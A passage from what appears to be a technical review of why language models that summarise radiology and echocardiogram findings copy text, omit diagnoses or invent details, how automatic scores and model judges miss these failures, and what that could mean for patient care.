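Copying may persist because of how software turns a model's probabilities into text. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a model has written "Calcified aortic valve with restricted opening." and has to start another sentence. It gives a probability of 0.30 to "Mean", the first word of a copied sentence about the gradient. It gives 0.18 to "Possible", 0.16 to "Findings" (as in "Findings suggest"), 0.14 to "Severe" and 0.12 to "Suspected", all of which would lead to a diagnosis. A diagnosis is twice as probable in total, but that probability is split among four first words because a diagnosis can be worded in many ways, while an exact copy can start with only one. If the software always takes the single most probable word, as Kang and colleagues' did, it writes "Mean" and starts copying the sentence about the gradient.

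Training encourages these failures because each report usually has only one reference impression. *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the loss pushes a model towards the exact wording of that reference and has no explicit term for factual consistency. If the reference used "severe aortic stenosis", the loss would penalise a model that preferred "critical narrowing of the aortic valve", even though a cardiologist might accept either.

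### When models learn to copy

In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) tracked copying while fine-tuning two pretrained models, BART and PEGASUS, on three collections of news summaries. At ten points during training, they had each model summarise 800 articles and measured how many of the word sequences in each summary came from the article being summarised.

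Both models copied heavily at the start of fine-tuning, probably because of their original training, and copied less as it went on. On XSum, a collection of one-sentence summaries that use mostly new wording, they soon copied as little as the human writers, BART after only 10% of the training. The reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail and MediaSum reuse much more of the source. On both collections the models always copied more than the human writers, and on CNN/Daily Mail their copying levelled off well above the human level.

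Goyal and colleagues suspected that the models were overfitting to the easiest examples, the reference summaries that copy the most. They checked the probabilities BART assigned to 1,000 training examples. In the two collections where BART copied too much, it gave the most heavily copied quarter of the references a much higher probability than the least copied quarter. The probability of the harder references kept rising with more training but didn't catch up, so BART continued to copy.

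They then trained a model for 3,000 steps with the ordinary loss and for 5,000 more steps ignoring the 20% of words with the lowest loss, many of which merely continued a copied phrase. The summaries became much less extractive, close to the human level. When they started instead from a version of BART that already wrote very abstractive summaries, it soon went back to copying under the ordinary loss. These experiments are good evidence that low-loss words cause some of the excess copying in news summaries.

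If the same dynamics hold for clinical text, models should copy too much where specialists restate most of the findings, though this still needs testing. The echocardiogram conclusions from Beth Israel Deaconess are an obvious place to test it, since they are nearly as long as the findings. Chest X-ray impressions use mostly new wording and should be less affected.

In the same experiments, the share of sentences with factual errors rose roughly in step with the share of wording not copied from the source. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) also reports that errors increase during fine-tuning. For a small version of BART, the share of faulty sentences rose by 8 percentage points.

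The training loss can't be the only source of copying, however. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes models trained on people's choices between summaries instead of on reference texts. They copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. Fine-tuning on reference summaries first reduced these figures to 6% and 30%. The original model sometimes copied, its copied summaries were usually accurate, and people rewarded them. A hospital that trained a model on clinicians' approval could get the same result if the clinicians mainly checked for mistakes.

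### Giving diagnostic words more weight

If diagnostic words count for too little, giving them more weight should help. *Weighting What Matters* (Weers, Rueckert and Menten, 2026) tested this on reports about retinal scans. It gave 56 clinical keywords, such as "drusen" (deposits under the retina), "late" and "several", a weight of γ in the loss and every other word a weight of 1, then divided by the total weight to keep the scale the same. At γ = 6, the highest value tested, the three diagnostic words in the 20-word example would carry 51% of the weight instead of 15%.

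The model wrote a report from the scan and was scored on whether the report gave the right stage of age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. On the full training set, training with the weights raised the F1 score for staging (1 is perfect) from 0.481 to 0.573. A model trained with the weights on a tenth of the data scored 0.490, slightly better than an unweighted model trained on all of it.

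Staging a disease is close to the kind of inference that impressions lack, so this experiment is the most direct medical evidence that the loss matters. However, the test set had only 86 reports, and the model worked from an image, so it had no findings to copy. The experiment therefore shows that weighting can improve a conclusion, but not that it would make a model write a conclusion instead of copying text.

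Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, blame ordinary fine-tuning for reports that reproduce common phrases and overlook rare findings such as tumours and fractures. They compared a chest X-ray model before and after further training that rewarded correct diagnoses. Its recall of the diagnoses in the radiologists' reports rose from 0.386 to 0.576. The new objective may not explain the whole gain, because the first stage of training froze the language part of the model and the second stage changed all of it. Within the second stage, putting extra weight on diagnostic words raised F1 only from 0.507 to 0.516.

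### Reference impressions that conflict

Trienes and colleagues found that 14,596 of the 122,500 MIMIC-CXR training reports (11.9%) have findings that match another report's word for word. Radiologists often wrote different impressions for the same findings. One group of 23 reports on normal chests had 15 different impressions, including "Normal. No evidence of pneumonia." and "Normal. No evidence of mass."

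Much of this disagreement is only a difference in wording. Another group of 25 reports, for example, is split almost evenly between the impression "No evidence of acute disease" and a version that specifies "cardiopulmonary disease". Some of it matters, though. One set of findings describes clear lungs with no pleural effusion, but a radiologist's impression for it reads "Improving bibasilar atelectasis and decreasing bilateral effusions", so one of the two sections is presumably a mistake.

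If a fraction qᵢ of the reports with the same findings have impression i, the average loss is −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the model's probability for that impression. The loss is lowest when pᵢ equals qᵢ. Suppose ten reports have identical findings. Six of the impressions read "No acute abnormality", and the other four each add a different piece of advice. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the plain impression a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1.

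Software that picks the most probable impression will then give all ten patients the plain one, even though four radiologists in ten gave advice. If the software instead draws impressions at random according to their probabilities, advice reappears but goes to random patients, because the model has no information about which patient needed which advice. The same learned probabilities can thus produce both safe generic text and invention.

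Trienes and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a "majority vote" among conflicting impressions, which would make it insensitive to small differences between findings. They also suggest that the loss may not settle when the impressions are evenly split. Both ideas are conjectures, since the team did not remove the duplicates and retrain. Most exact duplicates also seem to describe normal chests, so conflicting impressions better explain generic summaries of normal studies than missing diagnoses in complicated ones.

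Some reference summaries also contain text that no reader could derive from the source. Adams ran two automatic tests on the sentences of human-written hospital-course summaries, one for whether the patient's notes contained the same medical terms and one for similarity of meaning. Only 41% of the sentences passed both. Automatic tests miss some valid support, but even if the true figure were much higher, a model would still be trained on many examples of unsupported text.

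Goyal and colleagues observed this on XSum, where most reference summaries contain unsupported details. Their models learned the supported words early and with confidence and the unsupported ones later, so longer training produced more errors. The invented pager message at 4:45 p.m. in Trienes and colleagues' examples looks like a clinical version of this. Another generated impression also gave 4:45 p.m. as the time of a phone call, although the radiologist had recorded a different time. The systems had probably learned that impressions sometimes end with a call and that 4:45 p.m. was a likely time for one.

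Fixes for copying and invention may work against each other. When Goyal and colleagues ignored the half of the words with the highest loss during training, XSum summaries contained fewer factual errors. In an impression, though, the hardest words to predict probably include both the invented phone call and the correct diagnosis. Ignoring hard words to reduce invention would also weaken the training signal for the diagnosis, and ignoring easy words to reduce copying would strengthen the signal for the phone call.

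### Information the model never receives

Many models receive only the findings, whereas a radiologist also has the images and usually the patient's history and earlier scans. In *RadAdapt*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) asked three radiologists to each assess 20 impressions that a fine-tuned model had written for CT scans of the head. The radiologists scored the impressions well overall, but commented that the reference impression sometimes contained information missing from the findings, which the model had "no chance of summarizing".

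One of their comments describes a case in which a radiologist found a subtle dark area in the left frontal lobe and noted that there were no earlier scans to compare it with. The model invented a comparison, writing that the area was "consistent with prior studies". The comments cover only a small sample, so they show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs.

Kang and colleagues suggest that such mistakes can arise when training pairs leave out earlier exams. Reference reports often contain phrases such as "new from prior exam", and without the earlier exam the model learns to write them whether or not one exists. The researchers fine-tuned three medical models to write reports from chest X-rays, first from a single image and then with more views, the reason for the scan, the technique and up to two earlier studies. The extra information reduced references to nonexistent earlier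 studies in the impressions by 18.0%. A score of clinical agreement with the reference impressions rose by 1.3 to 7.1 points, depending on the model.

They also report that larger models gained more from the context. That is plausible but hard to judge from three models, which come from different developers and have three, four and seven billion parameters. For impressions, the smallest model received only the reason for the scan, because training with the full context failed.

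Trienes and colleagues got a similar result from text alone. They retrained their systems with the background section added to the findings, and most of the systems that write their own text improved on both collections of chest X-ray reports. Systems that only select sentences stayed about the same or got worse, perhaps because they could not combine the two sections.

The evidence is weaker for diagnosis. In *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three general models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on 301 patients with liver, lung or breast disease identified by pathology after surgical removal. The models first received basic patient details and the written findings, then also the main complaint or history, and finally the relevant laboratory results as well. The table combines the three models'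 answers.

| Correct diagnoses | Findings only | With complaint or history | With laboratory results too | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver (101 patients) | 67.0% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.2% |
| Lung (92 patients) | 72.5% | 74.6% | 70.7% | 87.0% |
| Breast (108 patients) | 66.4% | 65.4% | 64.8% | 60.2% |
| All | 68.4% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 75.4% |

Only the liver cases improved steadily, and no difference between rounds was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers suggest that liver cases benefited because blood markers such as alpha-fetoprotein are important in diagnosing liver disease. For the lung and breast cases, the laboratory results may have acted as noise.

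The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. DeepSeek-R1 got eight more liver patients right with the full information, but with about 100 patients per organ, that difference could be due to chance. The liver and lung cases also came with only the main complaint, whereas radiologists probably had the whole record. The breast figure for radiologists is artificially low because the scoring counted an impression without a specific diagnosis as wrong.

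Other errors in the study had little to do with missing information. GPT-4o misdiagnosed all 24 benign lung lesions in each of the three rounds. The models seemed to rely on broad associations, such as the link between middle-aged women and lung adenocarcinoma, a common cancer. They missed sclerosing pneumocytoma, a rarer and usually benign tumour that also tends to affect middle-aged women. More history would not necessarily correct this, and knowing a patient's age and sex may even have contributed to it.

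Missing input is therefore a strong explanation for omitted comparisons with earlier scans but a weak one for omitted grades and diagnoses. Although the 2026 study did not test fine-tuned models, its results make it doubtful that adding the history alone would restore most missing diagnoses.

### Stock phrases, brevity and model size

Models can also miss an inference by writing stock phrases, which often don't come from the findings at all. MIMIC-CXR impressions are most often four or five tokens long, typically a standard statement that nothing acute is wrong. A model that has seen thousands of these can lower its loss by writing one whenever the findings look roughly normal. That would explain why the 2018 network wrote "no acute bony or articular abnormality" for a spine X-ray and left out a slipped vertebra. A measure of copying would not have flagged this because the text was new. *Case-matched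 retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* warns that large language models can also drift into generic phrasing.

Brevity is a weaker explanation, because a conclusion is often shorter than the observations that support it. "Normal left ankle radiographs" takes four words, and the observations behind it take a paragraph. Still, a model with room for only two lines might choose the observations it is most confident in, and Idlbi's model did start writing impressions that resembled the findings after training on shortened texts. In the patient-summary experiment, Paschali and colleagues found that the effect of a concise prompt compared with a detailed one depended on the model. Brevity probably does the most harm when the training examples shorten a text by deleting words, as Idlbi's mostly did.

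Developers may also discourage inference deliberately. Van Veen and colleagues classed any medical text absent from both the findings and the reference as the worst kind of error, because they wanted the model to avoid inferring anything that didn't come from the radiologist. This is a reasonable precaution against invention, but it would also penalise a correct diagnosis that the radiologist had left out.

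Small models may simply not have learned enough medicine to draw the conclusion. Van Veen and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of a small model, T5, each pretrained on different text. Four of them can be ordered roughly from general to clinical text, and their RadGraph F1 for impressions of CT and MRI reports rose in that order, from 35.2 for general text only to 36.1 with biomedical articles, 37.6 with articles and hospital notes, and 38.2 with hospital notes alone. Some of the hospital notes came from the same database as the test reports, so the models may have trained on the answers. But the clinical version also scored higher than the general one on ultrasound reports from a different hospital, by 29.7 to 26.2.

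Increasing model size from 223 million to 738 million parameters also raised the best version's RadGraph F1 from 38.0 to 40.8. RadGraph F1 counts agreement with the reference on any clinical detail, so neither result measures inference separately. The brain MRI benchmark comes closer because it required diagnoses. On that benchmark, models with fewer than ten billion parameters did far worse than DeepSeek-R1.

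A further comparison suggests that fine-tuning can limit a large model's performance. *Structuring Radiology Reports* (2025) tested four sizes of Llama 3 on rewriting free-text reports in a standard structure. The researchers either prompted each model with instructions and examples or fine-tuned it with LoRA. These are the scores for the impression section.

| Parameters | ROUGE-L, prompted | ROUGE-L, fine-tuned | RadGraph F1, prompted | RadGraph F1, fine-tuned |
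|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 51.6 | 64.5 | 44.6 | 55.4 |
| 3 billion | 48.9 | 64.9 | 46.0 | 58.7 |
| 8 billion | 45.3 | 65.3 | 41.9 | 54.7 |
| 70 billion | 57.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 57.6 |

Fine-tuning improved the match in wording (ROUGE-L) for every model. It also raised the clinical content scores of the three smaller models, but lowered the largest model's by more than 11 points. After fine-tuning, all four models scored within about four points of one another on both measures. The largest model seems to have lost some accuracy in learning to write like the references. This is one result on a task where the original report may already state its conclusions, so it can't show that fine-tuning suppresses inference, but it is a good reason to check.

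### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different result if researchers change one thing and leave the rest alone.

| Proposed cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Fine-tune one model twice, once with extra weight on diagnostic words | More correct diagnoses and grades from the same findings |
| Conflicting references | Remove duplicate findings and unsupported sentences, then retrain | More specific impressions and fewer invented phone calls |
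| Missing information | Add the reason for the scan and the earlier report | More comparisons and answers to the referrer, with few extra grades |
| Stock phrases | Train on fewer reports of normal studies | Fewer "no acute abnormality" impressions for abnormal studies |
| Lack of knowledge | Ask the original model directly for the diagnosis | Wrong answers even without any fine-tuning |

The direct question is the easiest of these tests to run and could come first. Researchers could give the constructed echocardiogram to a model before and after fine-tuning and ask what the valve measurements mean together. If the original model can't name low-flow, low-gradient aortic stenosis, it lacks the knowledge, and changing the loss will probably not help much. If only the fine-tuned version fails, fine-tuning has damaged the model's ability. If both answer correctly but the fine-tuned version still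 leaves the diagnosis out of its impression, the more likely causes are the loss, the references and the style the model learns from them.

Lack of knowledge should matter less as models improve, although hospitals that can run only small models will benefit later. The effect of the training loss may also shrink, because a stronger model starts with a higher probability for the right diagnosis, but the 70-billion-parameter result is a reason not to assume this. Conflicting references will remain a problem, since a more capable model would learn a hospital's inconsistencies more exactly. No model can compare a scan with an earlier one it never received, though a better model may be more likely to write that no earlier study was available.

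## Why automatic scores miss the failure

To test any of these causes, researchers have to measure whether an impression contains the right conclusion. Clinicians can't read thousands of impressions for every experiment, so most studies use scores that a program can compute in seconds. Like the training loss, many of these scores give the few words of a diagnosis no extra weight.

### How the common scores work

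ROUGE-L compares a generated impression with the reference impression. The program finds the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has L words, the generated impression m words and the reference n words, precision is L/m, recall is L/n, and the usual combined score is

F1 = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose a cardiologist wrote this reference for the constructed echocardiogram:

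*Calcified aortic valve with restricted opening. Mean gradient 26 mmHg. Ejection fraction 30%. Valve may be severely narrowed despite the modest gradient. Recommend stress imaging.*

Impression A, the copied one, shares 13 of these 25 words in order. Impression C reaches the same conclusion as the cardiologist and gives similar advice, but it words both differently and shares only seven: "calcified", "aortic", "valve", "with", "ejection", "fraction" and "stress".

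The result depends heavily on how the specialist writes. Another cardiologist might skip the observations and write only "Possible severe low-flow, low-gradient aortic stenosis. Suggest dobutamine stress echocardiography." The table gives the scores against both references, with each hyphenated term counted as one word.

| Reference | Impression | Shared words | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
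| Restates the findings (25 words) | A | 13 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Restates the findings (25 words) | C | 7 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Conclusion only (10 words) | A | 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Conclusion only (10 words) | C | 10 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Most real references fall between these two extremes. But where specialists restate most of the findings, as in the Beth Israel Deaconess echocardiogram reports, ROUGE-L will tend to give higher scores to a model that copies.

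BERTScore is more tolerant of rewording. A language model turns each word of both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so "narrowed" and "stenosis" should get fairly similar lists. The program then pairs each word with its most similar counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. For generated words c₁ to cₘ and reference words r₁ to rₙ,

precision = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(cᵢ, rⱼ)

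recall = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(cᵢ, rⱼ)

where cos is 1 for identical directions. This would help C, but A would also do well. Suppose that 13 of the first reference's words have a perfect match in A, and the other 12 find a partial match averaging 0.7. Recall is then (13 + 12 × 0.7)/25, or 0.86, although A contains neither the conclusion nor the advice.

RadGraph F1 compares clinical content. A program trained on radiology reports extracts entities, such as "calcified" and "valve", and the relations between them, such as "calcified" describing "valve". It also labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain, so it can distinguish "effusion" from "no effusion". EchoGen's fact score works similarly. RadGraph F1 is calculated from the matching items, and two entities match only if their words and labels do. "Narrowed" and "stenosis" would therefore not match, and a missing diagnosis lowers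 the score about as much as a missing calcification.

Entailment checks usually need no reference summary. A classifier takes a passage from the source and a sentence from the summary, and predicts whether the passage supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Some versions score every pair of sentences and combine the results. Each sentence of A follows from a single sentence of the findings, so A should pass. C's diagnosis depends on four measurements and a guideline, so a checker that compares one pair of sentences at a time would probably find no support for it. The check only scores what the summary contains, so omissions can't lower the score.

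RadFact, a newer entailment score, partly fixes this. It splits the generated report and the reference into short statements and checks each set against the other, so the score drops when the generated report lacks a diagnosis that the reference includes.

### EchoGPT and the random-number test

The evaluation of EchoGPT, the Mayo Clinic's model for writing echocardiogram impressions, is some of the best evidence on automatic scores because the developers also asked cardiologists to judge the output. They collected 97,506 reports on 71,717 patients examined in 2017, set aside 2,000 reports for tuning and testing, and used the rest to fine-tune the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 with QLoRA.

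When the original Llama-2 was prompted with finished examples, it sometimes mixed them into the new patient's impression. It did this in 3.4% of the 1,000 test cases with two examples in the prompt and 6.9% with four. One output gave the ejection fraction as "57, 61, 75 (3 reports)". Fine-tuning worked much better, and EchoGPT, the fine-tuned model, beat the other models in 87 to 99% of head-to-head comparisons, depending on the score.

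Four board-certified echocardiographers then compared EchoGPT's impressions with the original cardiologists' for 30 cases, without knowing which was which. They significantly preferred EchoGPT for conciseness and had no significant preference on completeness, correctness or clinical utility.

That is a good result for a small model, but it doesn't establish that EchoGPT draws the same conclusions as a cardiologist. With 30 cases, the reviewers could easily have missed a moderate difference, and they agreed only slightly about correctness. The developers had also told them to rate the impressions only on information in the findings, because cardiologists' impressions often include information from elsewhere. This was fair to the model, but a reviewer could have taken it as a reason to ignore a diagnosis that the findings didn't name.

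EchoGPT did much worse on 1,000 intensive care reports from Beth Israel Deaconess. Its RadGraph F1 fell from 47.7 to 25.1. The developers blame differences in how the two hospitals write:

- The Boston reports have a separate conclusions section, which the developers merged with the impression. The merged text was long and often contained interpretation that went beyond the findings.
- Mayo's reports use standard sentences with measurements built in, whereas the Boston reports are free text and mostly leave the numbers out of the conclusions.

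The changed prompt for these reports may also have mattered. It called for ten bullet points and no numbers except the ejection fraction, which would rule out a valve area or gradient. The reviewers preferred the original Boston text on completeness, correctness and clinical utility, so the fall in the score reflected a real problem, but the score doesn't show how much of that problem was style and how much was missing interpretation.

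In one test, the developers replaced every measurement in the reports with a random number between 1 and 99 and recomputed five automatic scores, including ROUGE-L, BERTScore and RadGraph F1. The scores fell by only 0 to 5%, even though the reports no longer made clinical sense.

This is a serious problem for severity grading, because the grade usually depends on a number. An ejection fraction of 55% is normal and one of 25% is severely reduced, but replacing one with the other changes only one word. If A gave the ejection fraction as 60% instead of 30%, its ROUGE-L against the first reference would fall only from 0.65 to 0.60.

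The developers did not alter the grades, but doing so would have a similar effect on the scores. Replacing "severe" with "mild" in C would lower its ROUGE-L against the second reference from 0.48 to 0.43. These scores therefore can't establish that a model copies measurements correctly, grades them correctly, or keeps the two consistent. A developer who chose between two models based on a difference of a few points could easily pick the one that grades worse.

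The scores also agreed only loosely with the cardiologists' ratings. RadGraph F1 had the highest correlation with clinical utility, at 0.42, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in those ratings. The developers used it as their main criterion for comparing models. It was probably the best choice available, but a weak one for this purpose.

### Copied text and faithfulness scores

Scores that check a summary against its source have a different problem. Adams and colleagues tested several of them on the 29 hospital-course summaries their clinicians had annotated. They calculated the share of items in each of the 245 sentences that the clinicians had marked as wrong, then measured how closely each score tracked that share.

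| Measure | Correlation with the clinicians |
|---|---|
| Coverage (the share of words copied from the notes) | 0.457 |
| Entailment check | 0.453 |
| BERTScore, computed against the notes | 0.482 |
| BARTScore (how probable a language model finds the sentence, given the notes) | 0.539 |

Measuring the copied words worked about as well as the entailment check. Copying was a useful guide in this sample because the summaries contained so much of it. Their average coverage was 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the clinicians' own summaries. Their density, which reflects the length of the copied passages, was 39, compared with 12 for the clinicians' summaries.

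Overall, the scores that tracked copying most closely also agreed best with the clinicians. When Adams and colleagues switched to versions trained on clinical text, which depended less on copying, the average correlation across three kinds of score fell from 0.501 to 0.468. But on the quarter of sentences with the least copying, the clinical versions of BARTScore had correlations of 0.42 and 0.43, compared with 0.30 for the general version. A score that seems reliable on a model that mostly copies may therefore do badly on one that generates conclusions in new wording.

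Coverage, which measures the amount of copying, had a correlation of 0.391 with invented items, 0.249 with incorrect ones and only 0.021 with items that lacked important details. The other scores also did worst on missing details. The 0.021 figure is rough because the clinicians marked only about 27 such items. They also marked only items that a summary mentioned, so a problem the summary left out completely would not have counted.

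Omissions are harder to detect than additions because the summary contains no statement to check. A program can check an added statement by searching the source for support. To find an omission, it first has to determine what the summary should have contained. That is difficult for an impression, because a good one leaves out most of the findings.

A missing inference is even harder to detect. A program could list the findings and check which ones are absent from the impression, but that list would not include a diagnosis such as "severe low-flow, low-gradient aortic stenosis". Unless the reference names the diagnosis, the checker has to infer it from the measurements, which is the step the summariser failed to take.

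### Language models as judges

Since 2024 many researchers have replaced word matching with language models that read a generated report beside the reference and list the errors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RadReason*, trained a model with seven billion parameters to do this and explain its reasoning. It counts six kinds of error:

- a false finding
- an omitted finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
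- a comparison that the reference does not make
- an omitted comparison with an earlier study

RadReason was tested on ReXVal, a set of 200 chest X-ray reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors. The main measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the score and the radiologists always rank pairs of reports in the same order and 0 if they agree no more than chance. RadReason reached 0.730. GREEN, an earlier language-model judge, reached 0.640, RadGraph F1 0.516, BERTScore 0.507 and ROUGE-L 0.491. For omitted findings alone, RadReason reached 0.596.

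Like the 11 categories that Trienes and colleagues used, these six do not isolate a missing inference. The judge can count a missing diagnosis as an omitted finding, which is an improvement on ROUGE-L, but only if the reference names the diagnosis.

The agreement figures are also less impressive than they look, because they pool reports on different patients, and long reports on complicated patients tend to have more errors. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) found that report length alone has a tau of 0.546 with the radiologists' error counts on ReXVal, higher than the figures Li and colleagues give for ROUGE-L, BERTScore and RadGraph F1. Some of RadReason's 0.730 may also come from length, although it is well above the figure for length alone.

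Schwartz and colleagues therefore compared only reports on the same X-ray and measured how often each score ranked the report with fewer errors first. Random ranking would do this 50% of the time. The table includes CRIMSON, a language-model judge that weights errors by clinical importance, and their own score, RadRef.

| Score | False findings | Omissions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 46.1% | 51.9% | 50.2% |
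| BERTScore | 56.0% | 55.3% | 57.5% |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2% | 49.7% | 65.3% |
| RadFact | 76.9% | 55.8% | 72.6% |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 68.7% | 76.9% |
| RadRef | 69.8% | 70.2% | 73.1% |

ROUGE-L did no better than chance. RadGraph F1 was useful for false findings but not for omissions, and RadFact showed nearly the same pattern. The test was hard for automatic scores. Its "generated" reports were real reports on other patients, chosen because one such score rated them close to the reference. The test also covered only 50 X-rays.

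RadRef scores a report against the X-ray instead of a reference report. One model estimates from the image how likely each of 69 chest findings is, and another identifies which of them the report asserts or denies. The report gets credit where the two agree and none for a likely finding it omits. RadRef can therefore detect an omission even when the radiologist made the same one, which no comparison with a reference can do. On 200 reports for 100 chest X-ray examinations, half written by models and half by radiologists, its tau for omissions was 0.295, against 0.386 between two radiologists. The method needs the image and a fixed list of findings, so it doesn't check whether an impression follows from a findings section.

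Judges have more trouble with omissions than with false findings, even when the reference shows what is missing. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, inserted one to three false findings into some reference reports and removed one to three findings from others. They compared the number of errors each judge reported with the number introduced. With the same model as judge, tau was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for missing ones. All the judges undercounted when more than one finding was missing.

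The judge's instructions may be part of the cause. GREEN's prompt instructs the judge to count findings missing from the generated report, but also includes the line "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports." Bologna and colleagues kept that line in their prompt, VERT, which also asks for an overall accuracy score. Another prompt they tried tells the judge to consider only explicitly stated findings and not to infer new ones. This is a sensible way to prevent false alarms, but it would stop the judge from noticing a diagnosis that the reference only implied.

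Bologna and colleagues also measured how well judges agreed with experts' scores on 444 pairs of reports covering several scan types. VERT with Claude Opus 4.6 had a tau of 0.463, the best of ten models prompted without examples. Adding ten scored examples to the prompt raised the tau of a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, from 0.445 to 0.490. A fine-tuned model reached 0.578 but only 0.185 on a separate set of chest X-ray reports, so a judge trained on one kind of report may do worse on others, just as a summariser trained on one hospital's reports may do worse on another's. They give no separate figure for echocardiography, but VERT's tau with GPT-4.1 was 0.430 for ultrasound as a whole.

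A judge should also accept a correct conclusion in unfamiliar words. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Scalar Scores* with 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. In half of the pairs, the second report contained a clinically significant error, and in the other half it differed only harmlessly. They set a cut-off for each score that made it equally accurate on both halves. BERTScore was then right on 24% of each half and RadGraph F1 on 28.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Harmless rewording evidently lowered these scores more than clinically significant errors did, as happened with C under ROUGE-L.

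Language models were much better at spotting the serious errors, but they often objected to harmless rewording too. GPT-5.1 caught 98.5% of the serious errors but accepted only 42.5% of the harmless changes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 91.5% and accepted 84.0%. The 12 error categories include severity, size and uncertainty but, like RadReason's, none covers a conclusion that the writer should have drawn.

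*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to having such a category. It uses a language model to split both reports into single findings, pair those about the same abnormality, and grade each pair on ten attributes, including diagnosis, severity and certainty. The model could pair A's "restricted opening" with the reference's "severely narrowed" and record an error in severity. If it did not pair them, it would count the reference's statement as missing. C should score well either way. The ten attributes do not include follow-up advice, and the model still depends on the reference for the diagnosis.

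Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 reports and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. Its tau on ReXVal was 0.79, close to the 0.81 between radiologists, though both figures pool different patients. On 300 chest and abdominal CT reports with deliberate errors, its tau for clinically significant errors was 0.45. The tau between pairs of radiologists was lower, at 0.40, because they often disagreed about which errors mattered.

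A stronger judge may not help much. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight models, and GPT-6 Astra did no better overall than open models that a hospital could run itself. Asking the same judge for a single count of significant errors worked about as well as RadMatch's detailed procedure, so RadMatch's main advantage is that a clinician can see where each error came from.

In the CT benchmark, two radiologists ranked three versions of each scan's report by how well the impression answered the question behind the examination, which is close to the purpose of an impression. The radiologists agreed fairly well with each other (tau 0.67), but the best automatic scores only partly reproduced their ranking (0.38 for RadMatch and 0.39 for CRIMSON). All three versions were rewrites of a specialist's report with errors added, so the benchmark doesn't show how the scores would rank an impression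 that copied the findings accurately and drew no conclusion.

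## What can go wrong in patient care

Impression A would probably pass automatic scoring, so its effect on the patient depends on the people who read it. Suppose a general practitioner ordered the constructed echocardiogram because the patient was short of breath. The software drafts A, and the cardiologist agrees with every statement in it and approves it. The general practitioner reads only the impression, sees a weak heart and a gradient that suggests moderate stenosis, and starts treatment for heart failure. Nobody orders the stress echocardiogram or CT scan that could show whether the valve is severely narrowed.

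### From a copied impression to a missed test

No study appears to have followed a model-written impression along this whole path, though researchers have examined parts of it.

| Step | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes A | Individual examples of copied text without a conclusion | It happens often enough to matter |
| The cardiologist approves A | Experiments in which clinicians missed errors in AI drafts | They overlook a missing diagnosis as easily as a missing fact |
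| The referrer reads only the impression | Surveys of referring physicians from 1988 and 2011 | The habit persists and extends to echocardiography |
| Nobody orders the follow-up test | No direct evidence | The referrer takes the gradient at face value and asks nobody |
| The patient comes to harm | Untreated severe stenosis is often fatal once it causes symptoms | The stenosis is truly severe and treatment would have helped |

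There is the least evidence about what happens after the referrer reads the impression. A includes an ejection fraction of 30%, and most general practitioners would refer a patient with that result to a cardiologist, who would probably look at the valve area. The most likely harm for this patient is therefore a delay. The same omission would be more dangerous in a patient with low flow, a narrow valve and a normal ejection fraction, because nothing in the impression would look alarming.

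As a rough illustration, suppose 1,000 patients have low-flow, low-gradient stenosis and the model omits the diagnosis from 100 drafts, a made-up rate. If specialists catch half of these omissions, 50 reach the referrer. If half of the referrers read only the impression and none of those orders a test, 25 patients go without one. Since 5 to 35% of such valves are pseudo-severe, about 16 to 24 of the 25 have truly severe disease.

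If specialists caught 92% of the omissions instead, four patients would miss the test, and if they caught 42%, 29 would. These catch rates come from experiments described below. The calculation assumes that a referrer's reading habits are unrelated to how carefully the specialist checked the draft.

Even rare omissions could affect many patients. *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) gives Rad AI's projection that its reporting products will cover more than 80 million examinations a year. That projection may be optimistic, and the products do more than draft impressions. But at that scale, an uncaught omission in one of every 10,000 examinations would affect 8,000 a year.

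### What specialists change in a draft

The usual safeguard is a specialist who corrects each draft before anyone else reads it. In *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) studied how specialists handle such drafts. They fine-tuned a T5 model on 282,525 reports, then asked five chest radiologists to score the impressions in 60 chest CT reports and edit them if they wished. The model had written 40 of the impressions, and the original radiologists had written the other 20.

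| Average | Model's impressions | Radiologists' impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy (out of 4) | 3.56 | 3.75 |
| Style (out of 4) | 3.37 | 3.54 |
| Editing time | 18.3 seconds | 12.2 seconds |
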